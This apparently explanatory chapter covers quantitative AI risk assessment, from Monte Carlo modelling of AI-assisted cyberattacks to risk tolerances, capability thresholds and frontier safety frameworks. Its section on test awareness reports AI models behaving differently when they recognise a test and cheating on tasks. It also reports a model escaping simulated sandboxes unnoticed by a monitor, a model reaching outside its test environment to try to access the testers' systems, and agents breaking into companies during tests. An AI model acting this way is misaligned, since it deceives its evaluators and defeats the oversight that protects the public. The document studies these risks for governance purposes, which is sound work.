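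Uncertainty about the chance of success affects the total most. The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the total, and the chance of success has the widest proportional range. Its highest value is three times its lowest, compared with twice for the loss and 1.6 times for attempts.

Finally, the developer combines the ranges. Multiplying the three low values gives about $19 million and multiplying the three high values gives $180 million, but all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each input, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times to find the spread of results. If each range covers 90% of the possibilities, the inputs vary independently, and each follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), 90% of the results fall between about $29 million and $116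 million.

In the simulation, the top of the combined range is four times the bottom. Knowing the exact chance of success would reduce that ratio to about 2.3, while knowing the exact number of attempts would reduce it only to 3.7. The developer should therefore spend its research budget on estimating the chance of success.

The independence assumption probably makes the range too narrow. An agent that makes attacks more successful would also attract more attackers, so high values would tend to occur together. An expected loss also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Most governments would treat 24 break-ins a year costing $2 million each very differently from a 1% yearly chance of a single disaster costing $4.8 billion, but both have an expected loss of $48 million a year.

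### A published model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this procedure on a much larger scale in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Many of them work at SaferAI, a research organisation that specialises in AI risk management. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has four factors: the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each group makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

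They divided the chance of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use. An attack works only if every necessary step works, so

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

where each p is the chance of completing one step, given that the attacker has completed the step before. The product can be small even when each step is fairly easy.

The researchers' most detailed example is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees, in which criminals steal a company's data, lock its computers and demand payment. To estimate how many groups do this without AI, they started from about 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger gang. They assumed that about 200 of these are teams of around ten people, that 40% of the teams pursue companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and lock data, and that 29% of the groups left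 get in through a software flaw. This gave roughly 10 groups, though other plausible assumptions gave from 1 to 40.

They estimated 200 attempts per group each year. An attacker has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then running malicious code and a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, and after the remaining steps the overall chance of success is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery and lost business, not the ransom. The baseline is therefore

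10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

To account for AI, the researchers used two benchmarks to link what an AI can do to what criminals could do with it. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts estimated each factor assuming an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The ransomware model alone had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so it required up to 50 estimates from each expert.

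The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their numbers. Because this took so much work, the team did it only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, which allowed the team to compare their estimates with the human ones.

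The table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware, in expected yearly losses.

| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $9m | $103m | $1.7bn |
| Able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks in the study | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

With 2025 AI, the researchers found that the average risk rose, even though the most likely value ($103 million) is almost the same as the baseline ($102 million). The baseline is a simple product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

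The human experts expected far larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the chance of completing each step differed by no more than 6% on average, but the simulated estimates were as much as 70% lower for quantities such as the number of groups and the damage. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for criminals with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently overlooking the baseline.

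In seven of the nine scenarios, 2025 AI increased the expected loss, most for amateur phishing. It reduced the loss for espionage by top state hackers and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these two reductions partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Those ranges cut off the highest values and lowered the average, so the reductions are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

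Some of the study's assumptions probably make its figures too high. It assumes that criminals can use an AI's full abilities despite its safeguards, and it doesn't model companies using AI to improve their own defences. The figures could also be too low, because experts find rare disasters hard to estimate and the study can't include attacks that nobody has thought of. Multiplying a baseline also fails when the baseline is zero. Amateurs don't attack uranium processing plants today, so tripling the current number of attacks would still predict none. The developer in Case B would have the same problem with incidents like those in 2026, when agents broke into real companies during tests with no criminal involved.

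Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They think comparisons are more useful, for instance for deciding which risks to reduce first. That seems right, because the top of the 2025 range is about 200 times the bottom. A regulator who set a limit between $9 million and $1.7 billion would learn little from the model about whether the risk exceeded that limit. But the regulator could see that the experts disagreed most about the number of criminals and the damage, and could pay for better data on both.

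### What capability tests add

A risk model for Case B needs some evidence of what the agent can do, which capability tests provide. Testers set the system a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and record whether it succeeds. Governments now have considerable experience with such tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

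*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests of general skill, such as mathematics, from tests of how much a system helps people do something dangerous compared with an ordinary internet search. The second kind comes closer to measuring risk, and its results can go almost directly into a risk model. For Case B, the developer could give the agent to half of a group of security professionals, have everyone attack a practice network, and compare the two halves' success rates. But such trials are expensive, and no one can run a realistic one with a hostile state's best hackers.

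Even a good test measures ability, which is only one cause of harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) argues that analysis should often cover the whole arrangement of people, procedures and machines, because results depend on how people interpret and act on an AI's output. The ransomware study had to extend its tests to cover these human responses. It had no benchmark for extortion, so it linked ransom payments to Cybench, partly because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles. The experts disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

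In Case B, tests also come too late to inform decisions about security and spending, which the developer has to make before it has a trained agent to test.

### When a model recognises the test

A test result is useful only if the system would behave similarly outside the test, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months.

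A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most when it changes what the model does. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an assessor knows that the results are doubtful but can't correct them.

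*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared how six of the company's models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose and a false one shifted the results in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would otherwise respect.

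*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that seems to contradict this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that it could cheat on. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. But the line also gave the model a hint about what the test was for, so the result may still fit OpenAI's finding. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and the author calls the result tentative.

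A related problem is whether people can tell what a model is doing. AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this finding is based on tests run before models were released. One such property is that models write out their reasoning, which testers check for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. ifeng Technology, a Chinese news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Testers can learn less from a model's written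 reasoning as the model becomes able to work out more without writing it down.

Another AISI result shows how much a measure of ability can differ from a measure of risk. The institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain them, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, only about 16% of runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. The 45% figure is the one to use for estimating what the model could do if it tried, and 16% is a starting point for estimating how often it would escape when told to. Neither figure measures how often it would try without being told, or what damage would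 follow.

Successful cheating can inflate a model's score on a capability test by giving it credit for a skill it may not have. AISI built a monitor to detect such cheating, and treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. In one cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. Cheating of this kind is also a dangerous ability, even if the model lacks the skill being tested.

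For Case B, the developer should therefore give a success more weight than a failure when reading test results. If the agent breaks into a practice network and the testers have ruled out cheating, it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had poor tools or held back. Caputo and colleagues likewise treat capability tests as lower bounds on what a system can do.

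### The dispute over numbers

*Risk Tiers* came out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It favours numerical estimates wherever the modelling is possible. Assessors can use them to see how much harm to expect from a dangerous ability, and whether a safeguard makes that harm less likely or less severe. Where the margins of error would be unacceptably large, assessors should use a set of representative scenarios instead, or capability tests if scenarios don't work either.

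Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is particularly well suited to quantitative risk estimates. It has established methods and reporting systems, and AI will probably cause small losses in weakly defended networks before it causes large ones elsewhere, which would give modellers early data. Businesses already quantify ordinary cyber risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe a leading method called FAIR, which uses Monte Carlo simulation to express the risk as an expected loss in dollars. They also warn that scarce data and rapid change make such modelling difficult.

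Other harms are harder to measure. *Risk Tiers* considers the severity of losing control of an AI hard to estimate at all, because the possible outcomes vary so much. It also suggests that damage to fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, goes further. She argues that risk management assumes a knowledge of outcomes that nobody has for generative AI, because both the systems and the societies that use them can change, and that rules based on it can't prevent harms nobody can foresee. For generative AI, she would rely more on insurance and on compensating people after harm occurs. She considers risk management probably adequate for older AI built from explicit rules. The model in Case A learned from data instead, but its narrow task and long record give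 the agency much of the same advantage.

To set a premium, however, an insurer still needs a rough estimate of how often it will pay out and how much. Without that estimate, it tends to charge a great deal, cap its payments or refuse cover. Compensation also works only if the victims are alive to receive it and the company responsible can afford it.

A stronger argument against quantification is that it can create false precision. Someone who reads that ransomware costs $102 million a year will probably not remember that the figure is based on 10 criminal groups, when there might be 1 or 40. They then give the figure more authority than was ever claimed for it. A company could also choose favourable inputs, and few outsiders would notice.

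But replacing the number with a word such as "moderate" would leave the uncertainty just as large and make it harder to see. Two experts can both call a risk moderate while one has $10 million in mind and the other $1 billion. Murray and colleagues publish their figures partly so that critics can identify exactly which input they dispute. For crimes with some history, a rough number with its full range is therefore better than a label. Howell's objection is much harder to answer for loss of control, because a modeller would have to invent the baseline as well as the change, and a simulation would mostly make a guess look more precise.

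### Acting without a reliable estimate

Policymakers can also choose measures that help whatever the true probability of harm is. Three researchers took this approach in the *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, written with support from Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. According to the OECD post on the guide, they want policymakers to stop relying solely on predictions and to make society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and preserving the capacity to adapt as people learn more.

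In Case B, reducing vulnerability could mean helping mid-sized companies keep backups that an intruder can't reach. Suppose this cut the loss per successful attack from $2 million to $0.5 million. With 300 attempts a year and a 5% to 15% chance of success, the expected annual loss would fall from $30–90 million to $7.5–22.5 million. The backups would remove three-quarters of the expected loss whatever the true chance of success, so a government could justify paying for them before experts agreed on that figure. They would also help against criminals who use another company's AI.

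A company could limit the spread of harm by dividing its network into sections, so that an intruder who enters one can't easily reach the rest. The developer could also restrict how many customers' systems a single copy of the agent may access. The company might use short contracts with the developer to preserve its capacity to adapt, an aim similar to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable.

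Building resilience still requires estimates, though less exact ones. A government with money to protect either hospitals or the electricity grid has to judge which is more likely to be attacked and which attack would be worse. It must also decide when to stop spending, since it could always buy more protection. Resilience works best against harms a society can recover from, so someone has to judge whether recovery from a given harm is possible.

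Resilience also can't settle whether the developer should train or release the agent. Backups would reduce the damage from ransomware, but not from a biological weapon that the agent helped someone make. Even for ransomware, the remaining damage of $7.5–22.5 million a year would fall on companies that may never have used the agent, and the guide's three aims don't determine whether those companies should have to bear it.

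## Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a decision-maker will accept. It determines whether mid-sized companies should have to bear the losses that backups can't prevent. The agency in Case A chose its own tolerance when it set a limit of 50 misplaced urgent claims. In most dangerous industries, a government sets the limit and companies have to show that they stay within it.

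### How other industries set the limit

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in all four. Many of the limits are numerical. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. American nuclear operators have to keep the chance of core damage in a reactor below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large release of radioactivity below 1 in a million a year. France's limit for core damage is 1 in 100,000 a year. These limits apply to each reactor, so a country with 50 reactors that only just met the American limit for core damage would expect one damaged core every 200 years on average.

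Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its limits on the risk of death in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It treats a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who did not choose the risk and earn nothing from it. The HSE regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups.

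Between those levels, an employer must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Suppose that in Case A a caseworker could skim the slow queue every week for $60,000 a year and catch 30 of the 40 misplaced claims. That is $2,000 for each household that would otherwise wait three months for money. Under ALARP the agency would have to pay it, even though 40 is already within its limit of 50. Having a second caseworker reread every claim might cost $3 million and catch another 5, and the agency could reasonably refuse to spend that $600,000 per household.

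The Ministry of Defence applies the same rule to military equipment. Its *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* requires a project to show how it searched for all possible safety measures and why it preferred some to others. Critics call ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). ALARP also needs capable inspectors to judge each case individually.

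Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, and Koessler and colleagues found few that had set them through systematic cost-benefit analysis. The limits vary widely. The yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, but at 1 in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The two limits cover different activities, but that can hardly explain a 100,000-fold gap.

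Some regulators also require the probability of an accident to fall faster than the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times rarer.

### What could justify accepting a catastrophic risk

Each way of setting a limit reflects an ethical view, though regulators rarely state it. The main views can lead to different decisions when the possible harm is catastrophic and its likelihood is unknown. To compare them, suppose the developer in Case B has trained its agent and can either release it now or test it for two more years. The table gives illustrative values of each choice to society, in billions of dollars. If nobody can control the agent, releasing it now causes a catastrophe, while testing reveals the problem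 and leads the developer to scrap the agent.

| Choice | If people can control the agent | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −10,000 |
| Test for two years | +80 | −50 |

Cost-benefit analysis weights each outcome by its probability. If p is the chance that nobody can control the agent, the two choices are worth

release now = 100(1 − p) − 10,000p

test first = 80(1 − p) − 50p

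Release is better only if p is below about 1 in 500. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, testing is better at the high end and release at the low end. The analysis is still useful, because the experts now only need to establish whether p is above or below 1 in 500. But the −10,000 includes a price for human lives, and the totals don't show that the developer may collect much of the gain while strangers suffer most of the loss. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it deals badly with harms that nobody can price.

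The precautionary principle is meant for decisions on incomplete evidence. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version would support testing the agent before anyone knows p, but it doesn't determine how long to test or how much to spend. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its backers prove it safe. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong principle would forbid every option, since they all carry some risk. For example, two years of testing could delay a medicine that the agent would have helped to discover, and patients might die waiting.

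In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when an action could threaten humanity's existence, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He thought a person may risk her own life, but nobody has the right to risk the existence of humanity, including people not yet born. Jonas's rule doesn't require an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, but without some test of plausibility, any far-fetched story about extinction would be enough to stop a project.

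A related rule in decision theory, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, maximin would select testing even if p were one in a billion, because −50 is better than −10,000. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street.

The climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner answered this kind of objection by restricting the rule. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he used three conditions from John Rawls to define when maximin is reasonable: the decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner also required the threats to be realistic, which excludes the far-fetched stories. Sunstein similarly defended a narrow principle for catastrophes of unknown probability,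 as long as regulators account for what the precautions cost and any new dangers they create.

The choice in Case B meets Gardiner's conditions fairly well, because testing gives up only 20 of a possible 100. The conditions no longer hold if a rival is about to release a similar agent untested. The worst outcome is then about −10,000 whatever the developer does, so maximin gives the developer no reason to wait. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If a limit bound every developer, none could use that expectation as an excuse.

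Another possible basis is the consent of the people exposed. Consent partly explains why the HSE tolerates more risk for workers, who know about the danger and can ask for more pay. But the Case B agent could harm people anywhere, most of whom have never heard of its developer. If each of them had to agree, any one person could veto the project, and the same rule would have prevented planes from flying over cities. People also can't give informed consent to a risk that nobody can describe. But they can agree, through their elected representatives, on how to make the decision. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals in 1983.

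When the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, the best approach is probably to use cost-benefit analysis to find the break-even point, and to apply Gardiner's conditions when credible estimates fall on both sides of it. In the table, this means testing first unless a rival makes waiting pointless. But a developer could apply this approach correctly and still have no authority to decide for strangers, so their consent matters even though nobody can obtain it from each of them.

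### What the law requires

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act sets no numerical threshold and does not specify who makes this judgment. In practice the provider makes it, at least until a regulator or court disagrees.

The provider's freedom is limited because it must also eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Suppose the agency in Case A built its own model and is therefore the provider. Once Article 9 applies, the agency could not adopt a limit of 500 and accept the original 200 misplaced claims when a simple rule about evictions would cut them to 40. This duty sounds stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost, but cost is likely to matter because Article 9 covers only risks that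 the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate.

Commitment 4 of the EU Code of Practice lets developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk write their own criteria for acceptable risk. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a company that signs must define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four risks that the Code always includes, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may add risk estimates to the tiers. The company must then justify why these criteria keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model's capabilities or users who get round the safeguards.

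A signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

CSET (2025) sees value in fixing the criteria beforehand, because a company then can't relax its tolerance as a release approaches. This protection is incomplete. A signatory may still revise its criteria, provided it records how and why and gives the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore challenge a criterion it thought too lax, but it has no official number to compare the criterion with.

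California's SB 53 is more precise about the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
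- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. Large frontier developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but they choose the thresholds themselves. The HSE set a probability limit for a harm of similar size in 2001. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

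The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used the Case B agent for 1,000 separate break-ins costing $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, yet none of them would come close to meeting the statutory definition.

### Deriving capability thresholds from a risk tolerance

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose starting with how much harm society will tolerate. A regulator, or a company if no regulator does so, first states this tolerance as a likelihood and a severity. Analysts then model how a system's abilities could lead to that harm. They use the model to work out the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

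Suppose a government will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that frontier AI causes a catastrophe, and that five developers share this equally. Each may then contribute a chance of 1 in 50,000. If the developer in Case B estimates that its agent would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year without safeguards,

required reduction = (1/1,000) ÷ (1/50,000) = 50

The safeguards have to cut the risk by 98%. Repeating the calculation for less capable versions of the agent shows where to set the threshold. All the figures are illustrative.

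| What the agent can do | Yearly risk without safeguards | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explain published methods of attack | 1 in 200,000 | None |
| Find new software flaws with an expert's help | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5-fold |
| Attack a power grid unaided | 1 in 1,000 | Fiftyfold |

The risk passes 1 in 50,000 between the first two rows. The developer would therefore put its first capability threshold just below the ability to find new flaws with an expert's help, and a second below the ability to attack a grid unaided. It could then rely mainly on capability tests, which Koessler and colleagues consider much less uncertain than risk estimates.

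The developer can't work out its share of the acceptable risk alone. If each of the five developers took the whole 1 in 10,000 as its share, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. If a sixth developer joined, each share would fall to 1 in 60,000, and the Case B agent would need safeguards that cut its risk sixtyfold. Equal shares may also be unfair to a company whose model brings much larger benefits. A government would have to set the shares, or the companies would have to agree on them.

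The government's annual figure of 1 in 10,000 is also high by the standards of other industries. It is ten times the Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills ten people, and over a decade it comes to about 1 in 1,000.

A tolerance also needs a rule about which harms count. Koessler and colleagues suggest it could cover harm that comes directly from developing or using the model, such as an attack by a criminal, and leave out indirect effects such as lost jobs. Where a danger already exists without AI, they would usually limit the increase that AI causes. They want regulators to state that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

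A company can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Supporters of this approach argue that it lets the company spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm, and leaves the company free to find cheaper safeguards.

The main objection is that the risk estimates are unreliable. If the true risk without safeguards in Case B were 1 in 100, a fiftyfold reduction would leave 1 in 5,000, which is ten times the developer's share. A tolerance also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no one can easily manipulate the total. They conclude that for now a tolerance should inform capability thresholds without determining them. That seems right, but it lets a company overrule an inconvenient estimate, so the company should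 at least have to publish its reasons.

### What has followed since 2024

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and most chose capability. A year later, the EU Code made capability tiers the standard and risk estimates optional.

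Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that capability thresholds are still mostly used as a proxy for risk. The thresholds show that a harm is possible but often leave out what makes it likely, such as the number of attackers and how well their targets can defend themselves. They also work poorly for risks to fundamental rights, which performance tests may not reveal. The risk tiers of Caputo and colleagues and the cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues partly connect capabilities to risk, but companies have been slow to state how much risk they will accept. CSET reported in 2025 that acceptable levels of risk were almost universally undefined, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) called one company's criteria "vague and discretionary".

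Many developers now consider only a new model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. But AI companies choose different baselines, including human performance, their own last model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can grow unnoticed. Suppose each release may add up to 20% to the risk from the most dangerous model already available. After ten releases, the risk could be six times as high even if every developer followed the rule. A fixed limit on total risk, like the 1 in 10,000 in Case B, would prevent this.

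### The Commons report

On 18 November 2026, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for the government to take over decisions about which AI risks society should accept. They wrote that these decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers and industry. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others include the lack of legal powers to examine models, verify companies' safety claims and stop a release.

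Putting the definitions first makes sense because a regulator with the power to stop a release needs to know when to use it, and a company needs to be able to predict when that will happen. The UK has no statute on frontier AI safety, and the AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation. The MPs point out that this does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In Case B, if the institute put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and the developer put it at 1 in 100,000, the developer could go ahead.

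The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worked fast. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard evidence on 13 October, from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, four AI companies, the institute and senior officials. Its report, the first of a series, is much clearer about who should decide than about how high the limit on risk should be.

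The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so a formal response is due by about 18 January 2027. The government's earlier statements do not commit it to setting a risk tolerance. On 4 June, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that AI could transform science, public services and productivity, and that people had to use it securely to gain those benefits (Hansard, 2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the government's approach as focused on growth, but credited ministers with important steps on some risks, especially those to national security.

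Other MPs had raised the issue after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 4 September, the chair of the science committee wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### Whether developers should set their own criteria

Developers know their models best, and they can change a safety framework in weeks, while changing a statute may take years. A numerical risk limit that Parliament set now could be badly wrong and hard to correct. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. If companies try different criteria in the meantime, regulators can learn which ones work before making any compulsory.

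These are strong arguments for letting developers choose the capability thresholds and safeguards, but much weaker ones for letting them set the risk tolerance itself. Knowing how well an agent finds software flaws does not give a company special insight into how many deaths the public should accept. The company also earns the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm, so it has a reason to set the limit too high. And developers lack the intelligence that governments hold about who might use the agent for an attack.

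Military procurement offers one way to combine the two. Under the MOD's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance*, the contractor, the project's safety manager and a safety panel must agree that the equipment meets the tolerability criteria and that the risk is ALARP. Early in the project, they agree on how they will judge this. For Case B, the government could set the tolerance, the developer could propose thresholds and safeguards before training, and a public body could check the reasoning. The government could start with a provisional tolerance and a fixed review date, which would make it less likely to lock in a bad number.

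A single government can do only part of this. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes, US and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could use its risk tolerance to decide which models those companies may sell in Britain, but not which ones they train at home, and a catastrophe could cross borders. The governments of all five developers in Case B would have to agree on the total and how to divide it. The committee has asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it wants the UK to pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency.

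## Fixing safeguards before the capability appears

A government could have a risk tolerance in force and still face a finished agent in Case B whose developer had built nothing to keep the risk below that tolerance. Developers try to avoid this with if-then commitments, which are promises about what they will do once a system gains a dangerous ability. A complete commitment names the ability, the test that detects it, the safeguard it requires, and what happens if the safeguard isn't ready, because otherwise the developer has only promised to try to have it ready.

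The agency in Case A can base its promise on a harm it already measures. It will go back to ranking claims by hand if the monthly checks of the slow queue point to more than 50 misplaced urgent claims a year. The developer in Case B has to base its promise on a capability that nobody has seen yet, and some of the safeguards may not exist yet either.

Anthropic wrote the first well-known policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model gained enough biological knowledge to help make dangerous weapons, for example, the policy would require the company to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined the early levels of safeguards in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, because it couldn't specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. Other companies followed, and METR, a nonprofit that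 evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### Google's threshold for cyberattacks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The level for cyberattacks applies to Case B, where the worry is that criminals will use the agent to break into companies.

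A model reaches this level if it helps attackers with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google tests for this before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Its testers try to give the model the tools and extra computation that users would probably add. Google also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to warn staff if the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Later versions need another full assessment only if they gain abilities that could undermine the case for accepting the risk.

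Once a model reaches the alert threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans will mainly add safeguards. If Google judges that the critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable, it may reset the alert threshold instead.

The safeguards at the critical level cover both the model's weights and its use. For the weights, Google recommends "security level 2+", which is based on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation, with added protection against dishonest staff and well-funded criminal groups. Google accepts that states might also want to steal such a model. But it thinks stronger security would probably not be worth the lost innovation, because defenders can automate their work too.

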